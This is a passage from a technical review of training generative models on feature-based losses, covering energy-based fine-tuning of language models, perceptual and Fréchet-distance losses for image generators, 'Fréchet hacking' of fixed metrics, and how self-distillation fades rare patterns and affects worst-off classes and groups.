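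| Method | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 attempts correct | Validation cross-entropy | Conditional feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.484 | 0.715 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 0.483 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 0.535 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.548 | 0.771 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always picks its most probable token. The accuracies appear to be averages over three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and MultiPL-E has the HumanEval problems in eight other programming languages.

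Energy-based fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning without using unit tests. Its lead of 0.013 is small, and the table gives each method's best result, without error bars. Its lead over SFT is larger and appears on all three benchmarks. The two methods used the same data, but one pass took half an hour for SFT on a single GPU and about 36 hours for energy-based fine-tuning, in an implementation that Jelassi and colleagues call under-optimised.

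Larger models also improved, each using a frozen copy of itself. Greedy accuracy on HumanEval rose from about 0.35 to 0.49 for the 1.5B model, from 0.37 to 0.60 for a 3B model and from 0.55 to 0.69 for a 7B model. Although training used completions of only 8 tokens, the 1.5B model also had a lower feature loss on longer completions than the models it was compared with.

All the training code was in Python, so MultiPL-E tests whether the gains carry over to other languages. The base model's greedy accuracy there was 0.506, compared with 0.465 after SFT, 0.524 after energy-based fine-tuning, and 0.531 after reinforcement learning. When it followed one pass of SFT, energy-based fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.440 to 0.476, still below the base model.

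A second coding experiment used 40,000 samples of raw Python, which have no unit tests to supply a reward. Energy-based fine-tuning reached a greedy accuracy of 0.548, against 0.504 for SFT and 0.473 for the base model.

For translation, Jelassi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 sentence pairs. The reward for reinforcement learning was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The main measure was COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.725, supervised fine-tuning 0.717 and reinforcement learning 0.697. Their cross-entropies were 1.670, 1.782 and 2.454, respectively.

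The advantage of energy-based fine-tuning over SFT came only from Reddit comments full of slang and typos, which were unlike the training data. It scored 0.737 on these comments, while SFT scored 0.703. The two methods were level on film subtitles, and SFT was slightly ahead on a standard test set that includes news, at 0.747 against 0.740.

### What the results say about blind spots

Unit tests and cross-entropy do not use the frozen copy's features. If the model had lowered its feature loss mainly by making errors that the features miss, its programs would probably have failed more tests, and real text would have become less probable under the model. Instead, both measures improved. The cross-entropy of 0.207 is not an entirely independent check, because that run's loss included a small cross-entropy term. But feature matching alone reached about 0.25, still better than SFT's 0.289. These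 results are good evidence that errors the features miss are not widespread on these tasks.

The cross-entropy and unit-test results are much weaker evidence about rare errors. If training cut the probability of one real token in a thousand to a tenth of its former value, that change alone would raise average cross-entropy by only 0.0023, which the overall fall of about 0.09 would hide. Unit tests catch a rare error only if a benchmark problem triggers it.

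One translation that Jelassi and colleagues label clean and on-task shows the kind of error the loss could miss. It renders the English exclamation "What a way for spring training to end" as "Quel bonheur de fin de campagne de pré-saison", which expresses joy, though the original could equally express dismay. One example can't show whether the features captured the change, but a test could measure how much such changes of tone alter the loss.

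Across methods, a lower feature loss also did not reliably mean better quality. Reinforcement learning raised coding accuracy but worsened the feature loss. SFT raised the base model's COMET score from 0.644 to 0.717, although its feature loss rose from 0.637 to 0.690. On raw code, energy-based fine-tuning and SFT had almost the same feature loss (0.320 and 0.321) and cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501), yet their accuracies differed by more than four percentage points. Some of the benefit of energy-based fine-tuning may therefore come from training on the model's own completions rather than from a closer match in features.

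The most worrying result comes from runs that halved or removed the diversity term and had no cross-entropy term. According to the appendix, the ordinary feature loss fell faster in these runs than in standard ones, but cross-entropy rose and accuracy was slightly worse. A developer who watched only the feature loss would have thought training was going well. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though. According to a figure caption, both losses rose on the programming questions when the diversity term was absent. Adding a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.1 stopped the cross-entropy from rising.

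### Random weights, larger networks and learned biases

Jelassi and colleagues also varied the feature network for the programming questions, training without a cross-entropy term. Results worsened most when they removed whitening or averaged hidden states over tokens instead of taking the last one. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than the frozen 1.5B copy, and a frozen Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as that copy.

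A random network has learned nothing about code, so the result with random weights is surprising if the method works because its features encode meaning. But such a network almost surely gives different texts different hidden states, as the injectivity theorem shows, and whitening can amplify even tiny differences. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the model's completions with real text in almost any detailed set of features, with learned features adding a little more.

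A random network also has no learned association between nurses and women, so its features can't pass one on. Its good performance therefore suggests that the accuracy gains depend little on whatever biases the frozen copy has learned. It doesn't show that those biases are harmless, because accuracy, cross-entropy and feature loss don't measure whether a stereotype became more frequent. The pretrained model also generates the completions whichever feature network is used, so its own biases can still appear in them. A direct test would train one model with each feature network and count the pronouns in their completions before and after training.

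Using the 7B network did not improve accuracy. Either the errors that the smaller network misses matter little on HumanEval, or the 7B network misses them too. The two networks belong to the same family and probably learned from similar data, so they may well share biases and blind spots. Completions of 8 tokens may also be too short for a larger network to detect much more. A network from another developer, trained on different data, would be a better test. The ablations of whitening and token averaging kept the pretrained copy, so they provide no evidence about the effect of its biases.

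Matching feature averages may do little to entrench a model's own biases, because the targets are real texts. Suppose a model writes "she" for nurses 95% of the time, real texts do so 85% of the time, and the features encode the pronoun. The unwhitened reward favours "he" until the model's rate of "she" falls to 85%. This corrects the model's excess but keeps any bias in the data.

With four completions per context, however, all four would use "she" in about 81% of groups at first, and those groups could not train the model to prefer "he". The remaining groups make up for this on average with the unwhitened reward, but this is not guaranteed with the whitened reward, so the final rate could be different.

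The model's outputs also did not seem to become less varied. The share of coding problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 0.715 to 0.771. In translation, the best BLEU score among 16 attempts declined late in training under reinforcement learning, but not under energy-based fine-tuning with a cross-entropy term. These scores measure variety, though, and a model can produce varied sentences that all contain the same stereotype.

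### Whether the features are rich enough

The guarantee for the unwhitened loss requires features so rich that different distributions never share the same averages. Eight-token completions far outnumber the features, so this can hold at best approximately. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but do not prove it. The hypothesis is more plausible if it concerns only likely completions. After the first half of a line of code, perhaps a few dozen continuations are reasonable. If their feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the average features determine the probability of each continuation. With thousands of features, independence is likely for a few dozen texts. In open-ended prose, plausible continuations can greatly outnumber the features, and then this argument fails.

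Even where the condition holds, an error that changes the features only slightly may barely affect the loss. If the feature averages initially match and the right and wrong doses are 0.01 apart in feature space, shifting 20 percentage points of probability from the right dose to the wrong one moves the model's average by 0.002. This adds only 0.000004 to the squared distance between the averages.

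### The missing test with held-out features

Jelassi and colleagues report no test with held-out features, in the main text or the appendices. They do not state which network computes the feature loss in their comparison of feature networks. The nearest substitute is COMET, a separate network, which gave higher scores to translations from energy-based fine-tuning than to those from SFT. BLEU, which uses no neural features, was also higher for energy-based fine-tuning, at 0.182 compared with 0.160 for SFT.

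Research on evaluation suggests that a second network can reveal errors that the first network's features miss. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested MAUVE, a score that compares generated texts with human ones using a network's last-token features. They replaced 10 consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens. With features from GPT-2, the score fell only from 0.961 to 0.949 when the random tokens were at the start, but to 0.005 when they were at the end. With features from another network, RoBERTa, it fell from 0.969 to below 0.04 in both cases. The researchers found that GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby tokens, which may explain why an early error barely changes its last hidden state.

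In the experiments with energy-based fine-tuning, completions were at most 8 tokens long, so no error was far from the last token. Other users may train with longer completions. Lara and Domingo-Enrich report in *New fine-tuning of language models* that Microsoft already uses the method internally. The open-source toolkit Axolotl also supports it, and its guide, *EBFT Training*, includes an example with last-token features and completions of up to 256 tokens. Whitening is off by default. Newer models' last-token features may reflect early errors better than GPT-2's did, but developers who use these settings should check by inserting errors at the start of a completion and measuring the change in reward.

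The choice of the second network matters too. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) computed MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several embedding models, networks that turn a text into a single vector, and found that weaker ones could inflate the score. One commonly used model processes only the first 75 tokens by default, so errors after that point do not affect its features. The 7B feature network did not help in training, but a stronger network may still be worth using to check the result.

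## Image generators trained on feature distances

Images allow more direct tests of feature losses than text does. People can see most faults in a picture at a glance, and researchers can take held-out features from many image networks with different designs and training. The optimiser can also exploit gaps in the features more effectively, because image generators train on a gradient through the features, while energy-based fine-tuning uses only a reward.

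### A diffusion model judged by its own frozen copy

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise by predicting a real image from a mixture of that image and random noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 25 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a *latent*, a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

The usual loss is the squared error of the prediction. Lin and Yang argue that this is a poor measure of distance between images. If two faces fit the noisy input equally well, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an overlay of both, which looks like neither. They think this is the main reason diffusion models generate poor images without *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

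Their *self-perceptual objective* replaces the squared error with a distance between features. Lin and Yang first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with squared error for 60,000 steps and froze a copy. They then trained the original for another 50,000 steps, each of which works like this:

1. Mix a real image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ at a random noise level $t$, to give $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level rises.
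2. Have the model predict the image and the noise, $\hat x_0$ and $\hat\epsilon$, from the mixture.
3. Draw a second noise level $t'$, and mix both the real pair and the predicted pair at that level.
4. Run the two new mixtures through the frozen copy, and take the squared distance between its activations at the midblock, the layer in the middle of the network where the representation is most compressed:

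$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SP}} = \big\| \phi(\hat x_{t'}) - \phi(x_{t'}) \big\|^2$$

The second noise level is necessary because, at level $t$, the predicted image and noise always add up to the mixture the model received. The copy would then get two identical inputs, and the loss would be zero for any prediction.

Lin and Yang measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from Inception, a separate image classifier. Lower scores are better. On 10,000 captions, FID fell from 32.68 to 25.89 with 25 denoising steps, and from 29.63 to 24.42 with 50. Inception was not used in training, so these gains were on features the model had not been trained to match.

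The gain did not carry over to normal use. With guidance and a correction called rescaling, the model trained on squared error reached 18.67, while the self-perceptual model reached 20.65 at best.

FID also depended heavily on the feature network. When Lin and Yang used all the layers of the copy's decoder half instead of the midblock, FID was 42.42, far worse than with squared error. In a second round, they used the newly trained model as the feature network, and FID rose slightly to 26.61. This is a single small difference, but it doesn't support the idea that a model can keep improving by using ever newer copies of itself as the feature network.

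The self-perceptual model's predictions also contained a faint grid pattern. Lin and Yang traced it to the architecture of the frozen copy, which shrinks its input using filters three positions wide that move two positions at a time. They concluded that developers should ultimately train the loss function too, instead of fixing it in advance.

### The choice of layer

In *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2025), Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues tried the self-perceptual loss on a 28-block diffusion transformer and compared it with their own loss, which uses features from the decoder that turns latents into pixels.

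| Loss | FID |
|---|---|
| Squared error (baseline) | 4.88 |
| Self-perceptual, block 8 | 5.82 |
| Self-perceptual, block 16 | 13.40 |
| Self-perceptual, block 28 | 10.43 |
| Decoder features | 3.79 |

No block beat the baseline, and the middle one was the worst. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a U-Net, which shrinks its representation toward the midblock and then enlarges it again. The transformer's blocks all work at the same resolution, so it has no obvious counterpart to the midblock. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues also used guidance by default, and Lin and Yang had already found that their loss does not help a guided model. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but a developer can't assume that a model's own features will work in a new architecture.

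The decoder features are an intermediate case. The decoder is part of the same image generator but is a separate network, and its features have to keep visible detail because it learned to reconstruct images. The improvement held when both models trained for 48 hours on the same hardware, with an FID of 3.84 against 4.62.

The loss needed careful scaling. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues masked a few decoder activations that were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and could have dominated the loss. Weighting all depths equally gave an FID of 4.38, while weights that balanced the depths gave 3.79. On another dataset, images from the model trained with decoder features matched real photographs better in fine detail but somewhat worse at intermediate scales, a trade-off that a single score would not show.

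### Features with and without a pixel loss

Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, tested training an image generator on feature distances alone. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model from scratch on 100 million captioned images, using several feature networks, each with and without an ordinary pixel loss. The scores are Fréchet distances in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and lower scores are better.

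| Features in the loss | Features only | Features and pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.84 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.01 | 47.88 |
| SigLIP 2 (trained on images and captions) | 3,161.15 | 52.55 |
| LPIPS (based on the classifier VGG-16) | 158.45 | 48.65 |
| LILIE (invertible) | 55.78 | 53.01 |

Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 features alone produced degenerate images. The DINOv2 failure is striking because the evaluation also used DINOv2. Training probably failed because a diffusion model feeds its predictions back into the next denoising step, so pixel errors that don't initially change the features can build up until they do. Lin and Yang also trained without squared error, but they started from a model that could already generate images.

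Agarwal and colleagues designed the feature map LILIE to be invertible, so it encodes every difference between images, though some differences may barely affect the loss. It was the only feature map that, used alone, beat the pixel loss. But with a pixel loss added, LPIPS did better than LILIE, even though LPIPS discards information, so adding a second loss to catch what the features miss worked at least as well as using invertible features.

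### What the Fréchet distance measures

The losses so far compare each prediction with one real image. The *Fréchet distance* compares whole sets of images. It takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of the real images ($r$) and of the generated images ($g$), and computes

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

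where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has 0.3 and 0.6, the distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. FID is this distance computed with the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, which learned to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset.

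Researchers knew that FID could mismeasure image quality before anyone used it as a loss at scale. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that they could lower FID substantially without improving the images, just by matching how often each of Inception's top-ranked classes appeared in generated and real images. They also describe a generator that had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although people rated its images as worse.

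*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Chen optimised the pixels of 512 noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of a fresh set of real photographs. Both numbers are high because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. Chen also proves that for any distribution of features that varies at all, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance can't distinguish the two, whichever fixed feature space it uses. However, no generator produced Chen's images, so the result doesn't show that training a generator to lower FID would lead to images like these.

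### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

Every term in the formula is differentiable, so in principle a developer can use it as a training loss. But a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, and a training step can only carry gradients through a batch of perhaps 1,000.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by separating the two numbers. Their method, *FD-loss*, estimates the mean and covariance from many recent batches but sends gradients only through the current one. One version keeps a queue of the features of recent images. Another keeps running averages of the features and of their pairwise products, updated at each step by

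$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\, \mu_g + (1-\beta)\, \mu_{\mathrm{batch}}$$

with $\beta = 0.999$, and the same rule for the products. The covariance follows from the two averages. The real images enter only through their mean and covariance, which the researchers computed once in advance.

They applied this to generators that others had already trained. For pMF-B, a small model that generates an image in one step, FID was 3.31 before the extra training. Estimating the statistics from single batches of 1,024 images worsened it to 3.84. Using a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89, and using the running averages lowered it to 0.81. The largest version, pMF-H, reached 0.72.

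Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 rather than 0 because FID compares them with the training set, which differs slightly. By FID, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were. But people can still tell the generated images from real ones, so Yang and colleagues concluded that FID no longer tracks quality at this level.

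### A score over six feature spaces

They therefore built a score from six networks that differ in design and training. For each network, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the real validation images, and they average the six ratios. The validation images score 1 by definition, and pMF-H scored 4.86 after training on Inception alone.

The table gives the ratios for pMF-B after training on different features. SigLIP here means SigLIP 2. MAE is a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, was not used to train pMF-B.

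| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before FD-loss | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
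| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

The CLIP column is good evidence for FD-loss. Every kind of training lowered the distance in CLIP's features, so the improvements extended beyond the networks used in the loss. Training on three networks together gave the best average and the best CLIP ratio. To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each network's distance by its current value, so that a network with large distances can't dominate the loss.

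A worse score from one held-out network does not prove that the images got worse. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP worsened the ratio in the Inception column, but Yang and colleagues found that the resulting images had better object structure than those from the model trained on Inception.

The six-space score also has weaknesses. For the untrained pMF-B, SigLIP and CLIP account for two thirds of the total because their ratios are large. ConvNeXt may not provide an independent measure of these generators. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), which introduced them, describes an earlier stage of training that used a perceptual loss on features from VGG or a version of ConvNeXt. All six ratios depend only on means and covariances, so they have the same limitation that Chen describes.

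Even so, the score shows gaps that FID misses. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) trains a generator to match the distribution of real images in the features of pretrained self-supervised networks. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.43 for the paper's largest pixel-based model, better than the FID of real validation photographs. The model's ratio was 0.73 in ConvNeXt's features but 26.49 in CLIP's.

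Yang and colleagues also showed seventeen participants pairs of image grids and asked which had higher visual fidelity, collecting 2,929 votes. Participants preferred the models trained with FD-loss to the original models in all three families of generator, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator. All the trained models in this study had used three feature networks, so we cannot tell from the votes how people would rate images from a model trained on Inception alone.

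### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term *Fréchet hacking* for training that keeps lowering the target distance while the images, or their distances in other feature spaces, stop improving or get worse. They demonstrate it in two ways.

One experiment froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern added visible high-frequency artefacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Because the generator never changed, the noise alone caused the fall. This is worse than Inception's features failing to register the noise, because the noise moved their mean and covariance closer to those of real photographs. Training a generator to lower FID would therefore reward adding such noise.

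The other experiment used FD-loss on Inception features alone to train JiT-B, which normally takes many steps, to generate images in one step. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. Tracking a held-out network, here CLIP, during training is close to the test that the coding and translation experiments with energy-based fine-tuning lacked. The result covers one run, one interval and one held-out network, and the DINOv2 training results show that a held-out network can be misleading. But Gao and colleagues show pronounced artefacts in images from FD-loss training, which makes it less likely that the worse CLIP ratio is a false alarm.

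Yang and colleagues had seen the same problem. In a stress test, they trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The Inception score, which is higher when the classifier sorts images confidently into varied classes, reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. FID was still good at 2.09, but the six-space score rose to 50.66, and the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

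Less extreme training gave mixed results. When Inception was the only feature network used in training, the six-space score improved for all the generators that already worked in few steps but got worse for the JiT models, going from 15.65 to 22.48 for the smallest. That comparison is somewhat unfair to FD-loss, because the original JiT ran its network up to 200 times per image and the version trained with FD-loss ran it once. With three feature networks, the same model reached 5.53. How far a generator can exploit a feature space thus seems to depend on how much the generator has to change and how many different feature networks are used to train it.

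### Training the feature network to find the remaining differences

To fix this, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that keeps changing during training. It starts as a copy of Inception. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance, both in this network and in the three frozen ones, and updating the added network to increase the distance between real and generated images. The added network thus learns to detect the remaining differences. For example, if the generator starts adding a pattern of noise, the network can learn to detect it.

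The added network could inflate the distance by a factor of $c^2$ just by multiplying all its features by a constant $c$, which would reveal nothing about the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features with the mean and covariance of the real images, which cancels any such rescaling.

A network that changes during training can also help detect errors that cancel in an average, because it can learn new features whose averages differ between real and generated images.

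Gao and colleagues ran several controls for JiT-B. The last column shows the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which were used in this training.

| Training | FID | Six spaces | Three held-out spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three frozen networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, for as long as the adversarial run | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| Extra Inception network, frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
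| Extra network trained, no whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| Extra network trained, with whitening | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The frozen control used the same extra network but made every score worse, so the benefit came from letting the network change. The longer FD-loss run is harder to interpret. Its FID got worse even though Inception was among the training networks, so exploiting Inception's features can't be the whole explanation. Unstable training is another possibility.

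The gains were largest where FD-loss had left the most room for improvement. The held-out ratio fell 41% on the medium-sized JiT-L, from 5.46 to 3.20, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 on pMF-H. The method needs extra computation during training, but none when the finished model generates images. It is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the weight of the adversarial term from 0.10 to 0.20 returned JiT-B's six-space score almost to its FD-loss level.

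Gao and colleagues' scores are all Fréchet distances on ImageNet at a single resolution. The three held-out networks make it unlikely that the gains are only another form of hacking, but a human preference study would be a stronger test.

### Outside networks and a model's own copy

Other researchers trained Inception and CLIP for other purposes, and the generators in these experiments share no weights with either network. Fréchet hacking is therefore evidence about optimising against a fixed set of features, whoever trained the network. The experiments do not test what happens when a generator trains just as hard against a copy of itself.

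A copy of the generator would probably cause more trouble than an outside network, because it starts with the same weights as the generator and has learned from the same data. If the generator never learned to distinguish a hand with five fingers from one with six, the copy can't either, though an outside network might. The best results with FD-loss also came from combining networks that differ in design and training, and several copies of one generator would not provide that variety.

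A diffusion model, however, has to reconstruct images, so its features may keep details that a classifier can ignore. That would fit the fall in FID that Lin and Yang measured. But they did not track a held-out score as training continued, and they used only Inception-based scores. Running their method for much longer and scoring the images in six feature spaces would show whether a copy of the diffusion model is easier to exploit than Inception. The frozen-network control also suggests trying a version in which the copy keeps learning to tell real images from generated ones.

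These experiments show how readily a generator takes on the character of its target. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FD-loss on two sets of reference images. With 3 million images from the web, the model's pictures tended toward photorealism, while with 60,000 images generated by GPT-4o, they took on the stylised, illustration-like look of that set. None of the experiments shows a generator entrenching its own biases, which was unlikely because the targets came from outside the generator. If the reference images came from the generator itself, the same process would probably reinforce its own habits.

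## What a model keeps and loses when it is distilled into itself

An image generator trained only on its own pictures would have no outside source to correct its errors. Researchers have studied this kind of training most closely in classifiers. They train a classifier on correct labels, replace the labels with its predictions, and train another classifier of the same design on them. The second classifier is often more accurate on test data, even though it receives no new information about the task.

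One theory is that self-distillation improves a model by removing weak patterns, which can be noise but also rare truths. Another is that the second model learns features the first one missed. Separate experiments on *subliminal learning* show that a model can also acquire a teacher's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait.

### Weak patterns fade first

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed regression, in which a model predicts a number for each input. Their model is the smoothest function whose mean squared error on $K$ training examples stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$. The solution depends on a kernel, the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors. If $G$ is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, divided by $K$, and $y$ is the list of labels, the predictions on those inputs are

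$$f = G\,(cI + G)^{-1}\, y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a positive number that sets how much smoothness counts.

Any list of $K$ labels is a sum of $K$ fixed patterns, the eigenvectors of $G$. If a pattern $v$ has eigenvalue $d$, then $Gv = dv$, and the formula turns $v$ into

$$\frac{d}{c+d}\, v$$

The fit therefore keeps each pattern's shape and shrinks its strength. The eigenvalue $d$ measures how much the features vary along that pattern, so patterns that the features barely register shrink most. Self-distillation then uses $f$ as the new labels, and every pattern shrinks again. With $c$ fixed at 0.1, the remaining strengths are:

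| Fits | Pattern with $d = 1$ | Pattern with $d = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.031 |

The first fit is ordinary training, so five fits include four rounds of self-distillation. After the fifth fit, the strong pattern is about twenty times as strong as the weak one, up from less than twice as strong after the first.

In the paper, $c$ changes from round to round, because each fit has to meet the same tolerance on smaller labels. Mobahi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on $c$, and both grow without limit as the labels shrink toward the tolerance. Once the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere meets the tolerance, the model predicts zero everywhere. If the tolerance were zero, the first fit would reproduce the labels perfectly and later rounds would change nothing.

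This explains why self-distillation can help at first and do harm later. A model that overfits has learned noise, such as a wrong label on one of several nearly identical inputs. Such noise lies mostly in patterns with small $d$, so the first rounds remove mostly noise, while later rounds remove real structure too. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after three rounds of self-distillation. The test accuracy of image classifiers on the CIFAR datasets of small photographs also rose and then fell over many rounds.

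The factor $d/(c+d)$ does not depend on whether a pattern is true. Suppose the training inputs fall into groups, and the kernel is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The pattern for a group's shared label then has $d$ equal to the group's share of the data. With $c = 0.1$, a group with 90% of the data keeps 0.9 of its pattern after one fit and 0.81 after two. A group with 1% of the data keeps 0.09 after one fit and 0.008 after two, even if all its labels are correct.

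Unequal shrinkage can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Let +1 mean that a bird flies and −1 that it does not. Suppose the correct value for a penguin, −1, is the sum of +1 from a pattern common to all birds ($d = 1$) and −2 from a pattern specific to penguins ($d = 0.1$). The first fit gives 0.909 − 1 = −0.09, which still has the correct sign. One round of self-distillation gives 0.826 − 0.5 = +0.33, so the model now predicts that penguins fly. The model's general tendency has overridden an exception it had learned, which makes this a case of entrenchment.

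Mixing in the original labels limits the damage. If each new target is half the original label and half the previous prediction, the pattern with $d = 0.1$ settles at a third of its original strength instead of vanishing, and the one with $d = 1$ settles at 0.83.

### How a second model can learn what the first one missed

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give nearly the opposite account. They first observe that a photograph often has several features, each enough to classify it. A car might be recognisable by its headlights or its wheels. In their simplest example, 80% of the images in each class show both of the class's features, 10% show only one and 10% show only the other.

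A network trained on ordinary labels quickly learns one of the two features, and its random initial weights determine which. With that feature, it can classify 90% of the training images. The network memorises the rest without learning the second feature, so it reaches 100% accuracy in training but only 90% on new images.

The network's output probabilities contain more information than the labels. If the network has learned to detect wheels, it gives a cat picture with a faint wheel-like shape a slightly higher probability of being a car. A second network that starts from different random weights may learn headlights by itself, but it can't reproduce those probabilities without also learning wheels, so it ends up with both features. Half the time both networks favour the same feature and the second gains nothing, so average accuracy in the example would rise from 90% to 95%.

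Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and many classes. If a share $\mu$ of images show only one of their class's features, a single network's error is about $0.5\mu$, and one round of self-distillation lowers it to at most $0.26\mu$. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, self-distillation raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.1%.

The two theories rest on different assumptions:

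| | Mobahi and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Fixed before training | Learned during training |
| Second model's initial weights | Irrelevant, as there is only one best solution | Random and different from the first model's |
| Data | May contain noise | No label noise, several sufficient features per class |
| Rounds | Many | One |
| Effect | Weak patterns fade | Missed features appear |

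The evidence favours Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of the initial gain. They also tested self-distillation on kernel models, whose features are fixed, and it generally didn't help. One such model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 31.9% to 27.6%. This result is consistent with Mobahi and colleagues' theory, which predicts a gain only where there is overfitting to remove, but it does suggest that the gains in ordinary networks depend on learning new features. The later decline fits the shrinking patterns that Mobahi and colleagues describe, whereas the multi-view theorem covers only one round. Both effects may well occur in the same network.

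When a language model is self-distilled, the student usually starts from the teacher's weights, including in on-policy methods, which train a model on its own attempts. Because the student doesn't start from new random weights, it has no independent features to combine with the teacher's, so the multi-view argument gives little reason to expect a gain.

### Which classes and groups lose accuracy

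Average accuracy can hide the loss of rare patterns. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, distilled a ResNet-34 into a new network of the same design on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Average accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher than with training on ordinary labels, but accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. They picked the worst classes separately for each model, so the 2.6-point drop compares two sets of classes that may differ.

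Self-distillation can also help the worst classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points. When Lukasik and colleagues removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. In a similarly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, accuracy on the worst class rose from 60.3% to 64.7%. Rarity alone therefore does not predict the harm. Self-distillation may hurt a class only when it is both rare and hard to learn from a few examples.

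The teacher's confident mistakes are the likely cause. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. This resembles the penguin example, in which stronger patterns outweigh the one that identifies the rare case.

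Distillation can also make a model less accurate for some groups of people while improving its overall accuracy. When Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall but fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

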